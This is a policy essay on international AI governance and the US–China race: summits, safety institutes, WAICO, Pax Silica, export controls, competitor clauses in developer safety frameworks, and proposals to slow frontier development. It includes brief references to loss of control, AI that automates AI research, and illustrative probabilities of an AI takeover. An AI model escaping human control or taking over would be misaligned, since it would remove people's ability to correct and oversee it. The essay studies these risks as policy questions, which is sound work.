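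AI safety could bring a state influence or access. A state that wants to lead on AI rules may have to look responsible to persuade others to follow. A state that wants to join a group or obtain technology may have to accept conditions set by its members or suppliers. Port authorities do something similar when they inspect ships from well-run registries less often. Nuclear exporters also set conditions. In 1992 the main suppliers agreed to sell reactors only to states that let international inspectors into all their nuclear facilities, but in 2008 they made an exception for India, which the United States wanted as a partner.

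### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks after China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative, reprinted in the Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), gives equal weight to development and safety, calls for open and fair governance, and promises help to developing countries. Britain had not invited most developing countries to the summit.

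China attended the summit anyway and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but no state had to meet a safety standard before signing or afterwards.

Some of the competition was between allies. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in London, announced an American AI safety institute, while Britain was turning a taskforce it had set up that year into its own institute. The two institutes, since renamed, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

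Nine governments and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members compare testing methods, and none had to show that models built in its territory were safe. China was not a member, and in February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as its self-declared counterpart to the foreign institutes. This gave China a diplomatic presence to match its rivals', but not their ability to test models. The association mainly represents China abroad, whereas the British institute employs its own testers.

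### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. At the time, a foreign ministry official said the organization would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

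When 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, guidelines were no longer at the top of its list of priorities. SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, gives the three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) does include safety among the organisation's aims. WAICO is also meant to harmonise technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and those standards could one day cover dangerous abilities. But any state can join, and there is no sign that members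 must first meet a safety standard.

Membership has grown quickly. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, including those of Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members by November. China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November.

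China attracts members mainly by offering technology and training. Chatham House reports plans for about 5,000 training places, delivered through regional groupings such as ASEAN and the African Union. Many governments want this kind of help. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A state that wants votes and partners therefore has more to gain from offering technology and training than from showing that its models are safe.

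Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought it had few African participants. They were too dismissive about African participation, since ten of the first 29 members were African. Schaefer was more positive in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. Schaefer considered WAICO a more attractive offer than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing.

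The United States has its own club, Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica's founding declaration as non-binding and concerned with supply chains, so a country's record on AI safety doesn't affect whether it can sign.

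Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. None of the three bodies required either country to change how it regulates AI.

Chinese commentators present the choice between China and the United States as one between openness and exclusion. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts China's open-source, inclusive approach with American export controls and exclusive groupings. A government that accepted this contrast could prefer China without thinking Chinese models were safer.

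### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has tried to win other states' cooperation on AI safety. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he presented the country as an honest broker. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

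Burnham set out the proposed Manchester Compact on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

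The first three deal directly with catastrophic risk, and the third would add something that most countries' laws lack. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the prime minister's exchange with a parliamentary committee, in which he suggested that the experts might work inside AI companies. Byrne, a Labour MP on the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An agreement between governments would have to settle whether a company can redact an evaluator's work in this way.

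So far the Compact has no entry test. Burnham has not proposed that states show their developers comply before joining, or that states lose anything if their developers don't. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these could become the basis for a test. Britain is also not yet leading by example, since it wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

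Britain's wish for standing is only part of the explanation. Burnham was responding to a letter from the institute warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also told the committee that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

| Body or agreement | Date | Who can take part | Safety standard for members |
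|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | States that Britain invited | None |
| Network of safety institutes | November 2024 | Governments with an institute or similar office | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Chinese research institutions | None known |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | American partners | None known |
| WAICO | July 2026 | Any state | None known |
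| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | G20 members, perhaps others | Four principles, no entry test yet |

### Singapore as a meeting place

Singapore can't compete with the United States and China in building frontier models, but it can offer them somewhere to talk. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from both countries and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. Safety is a suitable topic because scientists from rival countries can discuss how to test or control a model without revealing how to build a better one.

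Singapore has kept ties with both sides. It belongs to the network of safety institutes and signed the Pax Silica declaration, while its national AI programme has built on Alibaba's Qwen. By the end of July, 37 countries had joined WAICO, but Singapore had not. Its government gains influence from being useful to both sides, so other would-be hosts, such as Britain, have a reason to compete for the same role.

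Competition between hosts could produce better meetings and more shared research, but it is less likely to produce strict conditions, because a host that demanded proof of safe practice might lose guests to one that didn't.

### Access to chips and models

Access to technology could be a much stronger inducement than a seat at a meeting. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first report Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Almost every other country depends on one of the two for advanced AI.

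The American government came closest to setting general conditions in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Eighteen close allies could have bought advanced chips with few limits. Companies building data centres in most other countries could have bought more chips if they met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

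Those standards did concern the recipient's conduct and would have reduced one source of catastrophic risk, the theft of a powerful model. But a recipient would not have had to test models for dangerous abilities or plan for loss of control. The allies got the best terms because of who they were. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply and has not replaced it, as Cheung and Wang recount.

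In June 2026 the US government went further with a single company, Anthropic. Worried about the cyber abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government restricted foreigners' use of the models and required export licences. The danger was real, but the restriction depended on the user's nationality, so it applied equally to a careful hospital in Germany and a careless one.

The restrictions were short-lived. The researcher Veronika Blablová already called the export licences "brief" in a comment for *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, which the Slovak think tank CEIAS published on 4 August 2026. She also thought that confusing American policy might make China look like the more stable partner. Kerry, who co-wrote the summit review, had called the measure an embargo and warned that it would damage American hopes of exporting AI.

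Partners reacted much as Kerry feared. Many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would still have access to American frontier models, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Participants also noted that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less available or affordable. The United States had held back its most dangerous models, which made its partners see it as an unreliable supplier. If other governments respond this way, states will lose standing by restricting exports for safety.

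American developers have since released some models to a small group first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early access could become a reward for careful users, but so far it has gone to trusted ones. An executive order of June 2026 shows the same priorities. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, with only a consultative role for the federal standards institute, which houses CAISI.

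### China's export controls

China has had less to withhold, because its main offer has been open-weight models. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the development bank that China founded a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. A bank can refuse the next loan to a government that breaks its terms, but China can't take back a model that foreign developers have already downloaded, or offer it again as a reward for better conduct.

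The export controls on AI that China introduced in the autumn of 2026 could change this for its strongest models. Chinese scholars had been making the case for controls for months. In May Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation to a round table at the Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and technology vital to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

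Huang's proposal is aimed at catastrophic risk, while Chen's is meant partly to keep a technological advantage. Both proposals classify models by their capabilities, regardless of how careful a foreign recipient is. The government's motives are also mixed. At meetings with Chinese developers, officials raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, found it unclear in July whether the talk of controls came from concern about dangerous models or about losing know-how.

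China faces the same trade-off as the United States. Chatham House expects limits on foreign downloads to make Chinese models less attractive and perhaps less popular abroad.

Governments have based access to chips and models on whether the recipient is friendly, and sometimes on whether it can keep them secure. None is known to have made access depend on whether the recipient tests for catastrophic risk. One practical reason is that most recipients don't build frontier models, so they have few dangerous capabilities to test for. A testing condition would matter most for China, the country to which the United States is least willing to sell.

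### Lasting institutions or rival clubs

The optimistic view is that states set up these bodies for prestige and later find serious uses for them. Britain's institute is the best example. It began as part of a bid for leadership, and its testers' results have since embarrassed both American and Chinese developers. Its warning also led a later prime minister, from a different party, to propose the Manchester Compact.

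Some evidence suggests that the search for standing has changed China's position too. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, noted that Xi discussed AI risks prominently in the speech that accompanied WAICO's launch, whereas Chinese leaders had usually mentioned safety last. Lu's explanation is that a country seeking to lead must address other countries' concerns, especially in markets where it hopes its models will spread. Xi's speech set out measures that TC260 adopted two months later in its principle on loss of control, so a speech meant partly for foreign audiences may have helped shape domestic guidance.

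This is the closest the diplomatic record comes to a race to the top, but Xi had also raised such concerns at home. He discussed AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier, and the loss of control over new technologies at a Politburo meeting in January. Lu adds that Chinese leaders paid little attention to the safety of the models themselves while those models lagged behind. Growing danger could explain the shift without any contest for prestige, as it could explain the changes in Chinese companies' release practice.

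WAICO could still spread safety standards once China has them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, says that countries that adopt Chinese models tend to accept the standards that come with them, and calls this method "using technology to carry rules". Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese and other models.

States can use the same method to spread other rules. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, expects WAICO to make state control of information seem normal as it trains officials and sets standards. This control would apply to political content and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together push countries into two blocs.

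The pessimistic view fits the membership clubs better. Both powers want as many partners as possible, and a safety test would turn some away. The institutes have done more for safety because governments gave them staff, money and models to test, and they could start without waiting for other states to agree. Britain is now offering its institute's expertise to other countries, which gives them a safety-based reason to work with Britain. The offer has no conditions either, but a government that accepts it will at least learn how to check the models that Washington and Beijing are offering it.

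## How rivalry is used to argue against safety rules

Governments seldom reward one another for AI safety, but officials often cite a rival as a reason to demand less of their own developers. They reason in three steps:

1. Safety rules cost developers time and money.
2. The leading country is only months ahead, so a small delay could cost it the lead.
3. A hostile state with the best AI would be worse than the extra risk from developing AI with fewer precautions.

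In terms of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, people who use rivalry to argue against safety rules believe that the leading state has a small lead and that enmity between the rivals is high. Together, these conditions leave the winner with little ability to take safety precautions.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) and describes it as a bet that a country can win first and deal with the dangers later. Senator Ted Cruz expressed the view when he announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race". He said America should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

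Dario Amodei of Anthropic also worries about a short lead, but he would protect the American lead with export controls and use some of it for safety, whereas Cruz would protect it by sparing developers from rules. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that if the two countries were neck and neck, both would have strong economic and military reasons to press on and almost nothing to hold them back. On this view, a lead gives developers room to be cautious, and keeping advanced chips out of China protects that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is not to squander their advantage in computing power.

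Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* collects examples of this argument from before frontier AI. At a hearing on data privacy, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple warned that antitrust bills would undermine American leadership in technology. Because the industry has also used the argument against rules unrelated to catastrophic risk, its use against a particular safety rule is weak evidence that the rule would help China.

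### Vance in Paris and the fight over state laws

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the think tank ORF Middle East. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Months later the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took on the new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

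In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) lists competition with China as one of several causes. Some Republicans suspected that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The administration also resented European fines on American technology companies, and Trump had a long record of leaving international agreements. A government with these views might well have refused to sign the statement even if China had no AI industry. The statement was mainly about ethics, so the refusal did not remove any rule on catastrophic risk.

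A few months later, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *In 10 years, all bets are off* describes the argument for the ban, that inconsistent state laws could burden companies and weaken America against China. Amodei sympathised with these concerns but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

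In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order again presented lighter regulation as a condition of winning the race. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. Illinois passed its stricter law the following summer.

Competition with China looks more like a convenient reason for overriding state AI laws than the real one. Abiri quotes a March 2025 request to the White House in which OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief from 781 state bills. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. A company would rather follow one set of rules than 50, regardless of who its competitors were. The ten-year ban on state AI laws would also have covered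 laws that have little effect on who trains the best model, such as those on AI in hiring.

### France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

France changed its position on the EU AI Act before Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the law to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it was arguing alongside Germany and Italy for voluntary self-regulation of those models, so that European companies could compete in what their joint paper called the "global race of AI". In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. Kraus recounts that Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

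Competition probably drove this reversal. But Mistral needed to catch up with American companies, so the French government was protecting a national champion from an ally's firms. The attempt also failed, since the final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

Pressure on the AI Act returned in 2025. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for AI, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's introduction, and the Trump administration lobbied against the Act. In November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was competitiveness, and another was that the technical standards for complying with the duties were late.

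The proposal left in place the main duties for general-purpose models, including those on catastrophic risk. Competitive pressure therefore most weakened the half of the law that other countries have copied most. Delay in Brussels could make those countries less willing to enforce their own versions.

### China's softer rules on generative AI

Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest too. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2024 China's ambassador to the United Nations said countries that fell behind would lose the initiative.

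Abiri finds signs of the same reasoning in the rules on generative AI that China issued in July 2023. Regulators had dropped the draft's general requirement for a licence before release and its requirement that generated content be accurate. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang concluded that China kept its AI rules lenient to avoid holding back its companies in the global race.

Chinese companies had an obvious interest in telling regulators this, and regulators had already softened the wording of the deepfake rules at companies' request. But there is little public record of what companies said in 2023. Policymaking in Beijing is opaque, and Abiri acknowledges that scholars have to infer motives from public statements and changes between drafts. Regulators may also have made the changes because no chatbot of the time could have met a strict accuracy requirement.

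The regulators still required companies to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and follow "core socialist values". Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. The Chinese government was therefore willing to accept a delay nearly as long as America's average lead to control political content. This counts against the claim that China will never slow its developers down, though it doesn't show that Beijing would accept the same delay to reduce catastrophic risk.

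### Trump's reply to the calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google also said they supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Trump gave his "whoever wins AI wins" answer the next day.

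*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump also blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would help to address the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Chen reports that Johnson wanted safeguards but described losing America's edge as a threat to national security.

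*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House accord on superintelligence, signed at the end of the month, was voluntary and relied partly on oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump had also turned down calls to cooperate with Beijing. Yet his White House had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

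Rivalry is more likely to have driven this decision than any of the earlier American ones. The heads of the leading companies had publicly accepted a slower pace, so Trump was not simply repeating their objections. But he also denied that the dangers were real, which would have been reason enough to reject safety rules even without competition from China.

Officials' views on chip exports can help show whether they mean the argument, because exports affect the race far more directly than safety rules do. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the White House adviser David Sacks strongly opposed safety regulation while working to loosen controls on chip sales. Supporters of exports reply that selling chips to China discourages it from making its own. Alexander finds this naive, because China has usually learned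 to make the technology it bought. If he is right, Sacks's two positions are hard to reconcile with a wish to keep America's lead above all else.

### Clauses about competitors in safety frameworks

Developers have written similar reasoning into their own safety frameworks. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have had to consult governments first.

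By October 2024 the condition was much broader. Anthropic might lower its requirements if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under it, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer, and the company's adoption of its measures depends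 partly on whether others adopt similar ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

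An American company could trigger any of these clauses as easily as a Chinese one. The clauses share a weakness with DeepSeek's tiers, which is that one careless release can lead every developer with such a clause to loosen its safeguards. GLM-5.3 is the kind of release these clauses describe, because attackers could easily get past its safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

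### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri does not dispute that the United States and China are racing. He asks instead whether cutting safety rules would achieve what its supporters want, and argues that it could do so only if three premises all hold:

1. A burst of faster progress produces a durable lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than weaker oversight takes away.

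To support the first premise, he cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spread through open-weight releases, leaks and researchers who changed jobs, and the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years.

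These figures show that rivals can soon match any particular model, but the leading American companies have kept renewing their short lead. The gap Stanford measured had widened again by the spring of 2026, and on Epoch AI's figures Chinese models trailed throughout the three years to the end of 2025.

The value of a few months' lead depends on what the leader can do with it. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a brief period of superiority brought decisive benefits. Some people expect such benefits once AI can build better AI, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has begun to build better AI across the industry and that this has drastically sped up progress since the summer.

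In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that such a lead would decide much. He asks how a marginally better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, there would be little reason to assume that the United States still controlled it. A short lead would therefore be most valuable in the scenario where loss of control is most likely.

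### What safety rules cost

The second premise is easier to check. Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, starting with the tests for dangerous abilities. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, and he allowed $25 million for testing at a large company. He thought OpenAI's next major training run would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent to that cost.

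People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the true figure to about 1%. Outside audits and a system for tracking the location of chips, which safety advocates wanted next, might add another 1%. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

Alexander compared this with the effect of chip policy, using the Institute for Progress think tank's projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026.

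| Chip policy | Computing power added by the US for each unit added by China |
|---|---|
| Export controls with no smuggling | 31 |
| Export controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 |
| Direct sales of advanced chips to China | about 2 |

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% cost would shorten the lead by only three to six days.

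This estimate accounts for money much better than for delays. A review that delays each model by 30 days, the most the American executive order of June 2026 asks for, would use up about a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December. Baidu's six-month wait would have used up all of it. The second premise is therefore false of the laws American states have passed, but it could be true of a strict approval system or a deliberate slowdown.

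Abiri replies that careful design can keep delays short. After Baidu's long wait, most leading Chinese models passed the official assessment within weeks, once companies and regulators had standardised the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median approval time for new drugs from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. He also cites a British scheme in which new financial firms tested products under a regulator's supervision and raised 15% more funding. That example is weaker, since the firms had volunteered and the regulator's approval may have reassured investors. It provides little evidence about a developer forced to hold back a model.

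Safety rules may even help the country that adopts them. Astral Codex Ten notes that SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Tracking where chips go would help stop smuggling. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would otherwise lead a frightened government to impose far harsher ones.

### Whether going faster makes a country safer

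Abiri considers the third premise the most important and the least plausible. If capabilities spread within months, a country that removes its safeguards soon faces rivals with the same dangerous capabilities, while its own models are easier to misuse and harder to control. His examples of the risks include disinformation, cyberattacks, biological weapons and, in the long run, AI that nobody can control.

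He does not weigh these dangers against the danger of losing the race in numbers, but a simple illustration shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a leader who rushes is certain to stay ahead, while one who is careful runs a lower risk of catastrophe but may be overtaken. Make the assumption most favourable to rushing, that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. If r is the chance of catastrophe when the leader rushes and s is the chance when it is careful, being careful is still the better choice as long as the probability of being overtaken is below

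1 − (1 − r)/(1 − s).

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example, not a forecast, in which the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if American companies go at full speed and about 40% under a strict system of risk limits. With these figures, the United States should choose caution unless doing so carried at least a 58% risk of losing the lead. But if the takeover risks were 10% and 5%, that threshold would be only about 5%.

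Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, as Trump appears to, can reasonably refuse to risk the lead for a small improvement in safety, but someone who accepts the warnings of the AI companies' own leaders cannot, even if they fear China as much as Trump does.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately limiting how fast AI advances.

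The AI Futures Project responded with options that the United States could begin alone:

- **Pause:** Companies stop improving their best models for a time, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Fixed shares:** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
- **Older assistants:** Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
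- **Risk limit:** Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

By September, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was not enough without a slower pace of development. He was convinced by AI's acceleration of AI research and by the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

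He presented the plan as part of Anthropic's long effort to start a race to the top, but only the first of its three steps relies on one company setting an example. The other two need agreements, and he warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of competition on safety, he had in effect decided that competition would not be enough.

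In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and slower development at the frontier. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

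These proposals deal with the Chinese threat to the lead in three ways. One is to assume that China would slow down too, because its developers would have less to distil and, as the AI Futures Project adds, less to steal. *America First* makes a similar argument about open-weight models from other countries but acknowledges that it is speculation.

The United States could also make its limits conditional on what China does. Under the AI Futures Project's risk limit, Washington would start with the lowest risk it could reach without losing the lead. It could then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This would give Beijing some reason to regulate, if it fears the technology and can see what American companies are doing.

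Amodei relies most on a third method, holding China back directly. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Such controls could give American developers time for safety work. They would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in the controls.

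Beijing saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chen reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, said AI governance should not lock in existing advantages. The objection is self-interested, but the difficulty it raises is real, because Chinese leaders would gain little by joining a slowdown designed to keep China behind. To join, they would have to fear AI itself enough to accept limits that left the United States ahead.

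## Whether safer leaders are enough

A slowdown without China would leave out much of the world's frontier AI. Each of the rules and release practices described so far also leaves out some developers. How far careful developers can protect everyone else depends on how their separate efforts combine.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate efforts can produce a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it:

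- **Sum of efforts:** Every contribution counts equally. If ten factories share a valley, a tonne less smoke from any of them cleans the air by the same amount.
- **Best effort:** Only the largest contribution counts. If one laboratory finds a vaccine and publishes it, the failures of the others do no harm.
- **Weakest effort:** Only the smallest contribution counts. A dyke around an island protects it only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

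In theory, people should be most tempted to leave the work to others when the best single effort determines the outcome for everyone, and least tempted when the weakest effort does, because then nobody else can make up for their shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The finding is less encouraging for AI, because a player who contributes little in such a game saves only the cost of contributing, whereas a careless developer may also win the race. And when the weakest effort determines the outcome, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it gave up its promise to unilaterally stop training.

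### An example with five developers

Suppose that five developers have a 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The numbers are invented. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.686,

so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 31.4%.

| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
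|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Safest developer improves by one point, from 1% to 0 | 30.8% |
| Least safe developer improves by one point, from 20% to 19% | 30.6% |
| Safest developer halves its risk, to 0.5% | 31.1% |
| Least safe developer halves its risk, to 10% | 22.9% |
| The four safest all reach 0 | 20.0% |

If accidents are independent, cutting risk by one percentage point helps almost equally whichever developer does it, so overall safety depends roughly on the sum of developers' efforts. But the safest developer can cut its risk by at most one point, while the least safe can cut its risk by 20. Halving the least safe developer's risk reduces the total about 25 times as much as halving the safest developer's risk. Even if the other four developers were perfectly safe, the least safe one would still pose a 20% chance of catastrophe.

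Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and some train on one another's outputs. In the extreme case, the safer developers would fail only when the least safe one failed too. The total risk would then be 20%, and no improvement by the other four would reduce it.

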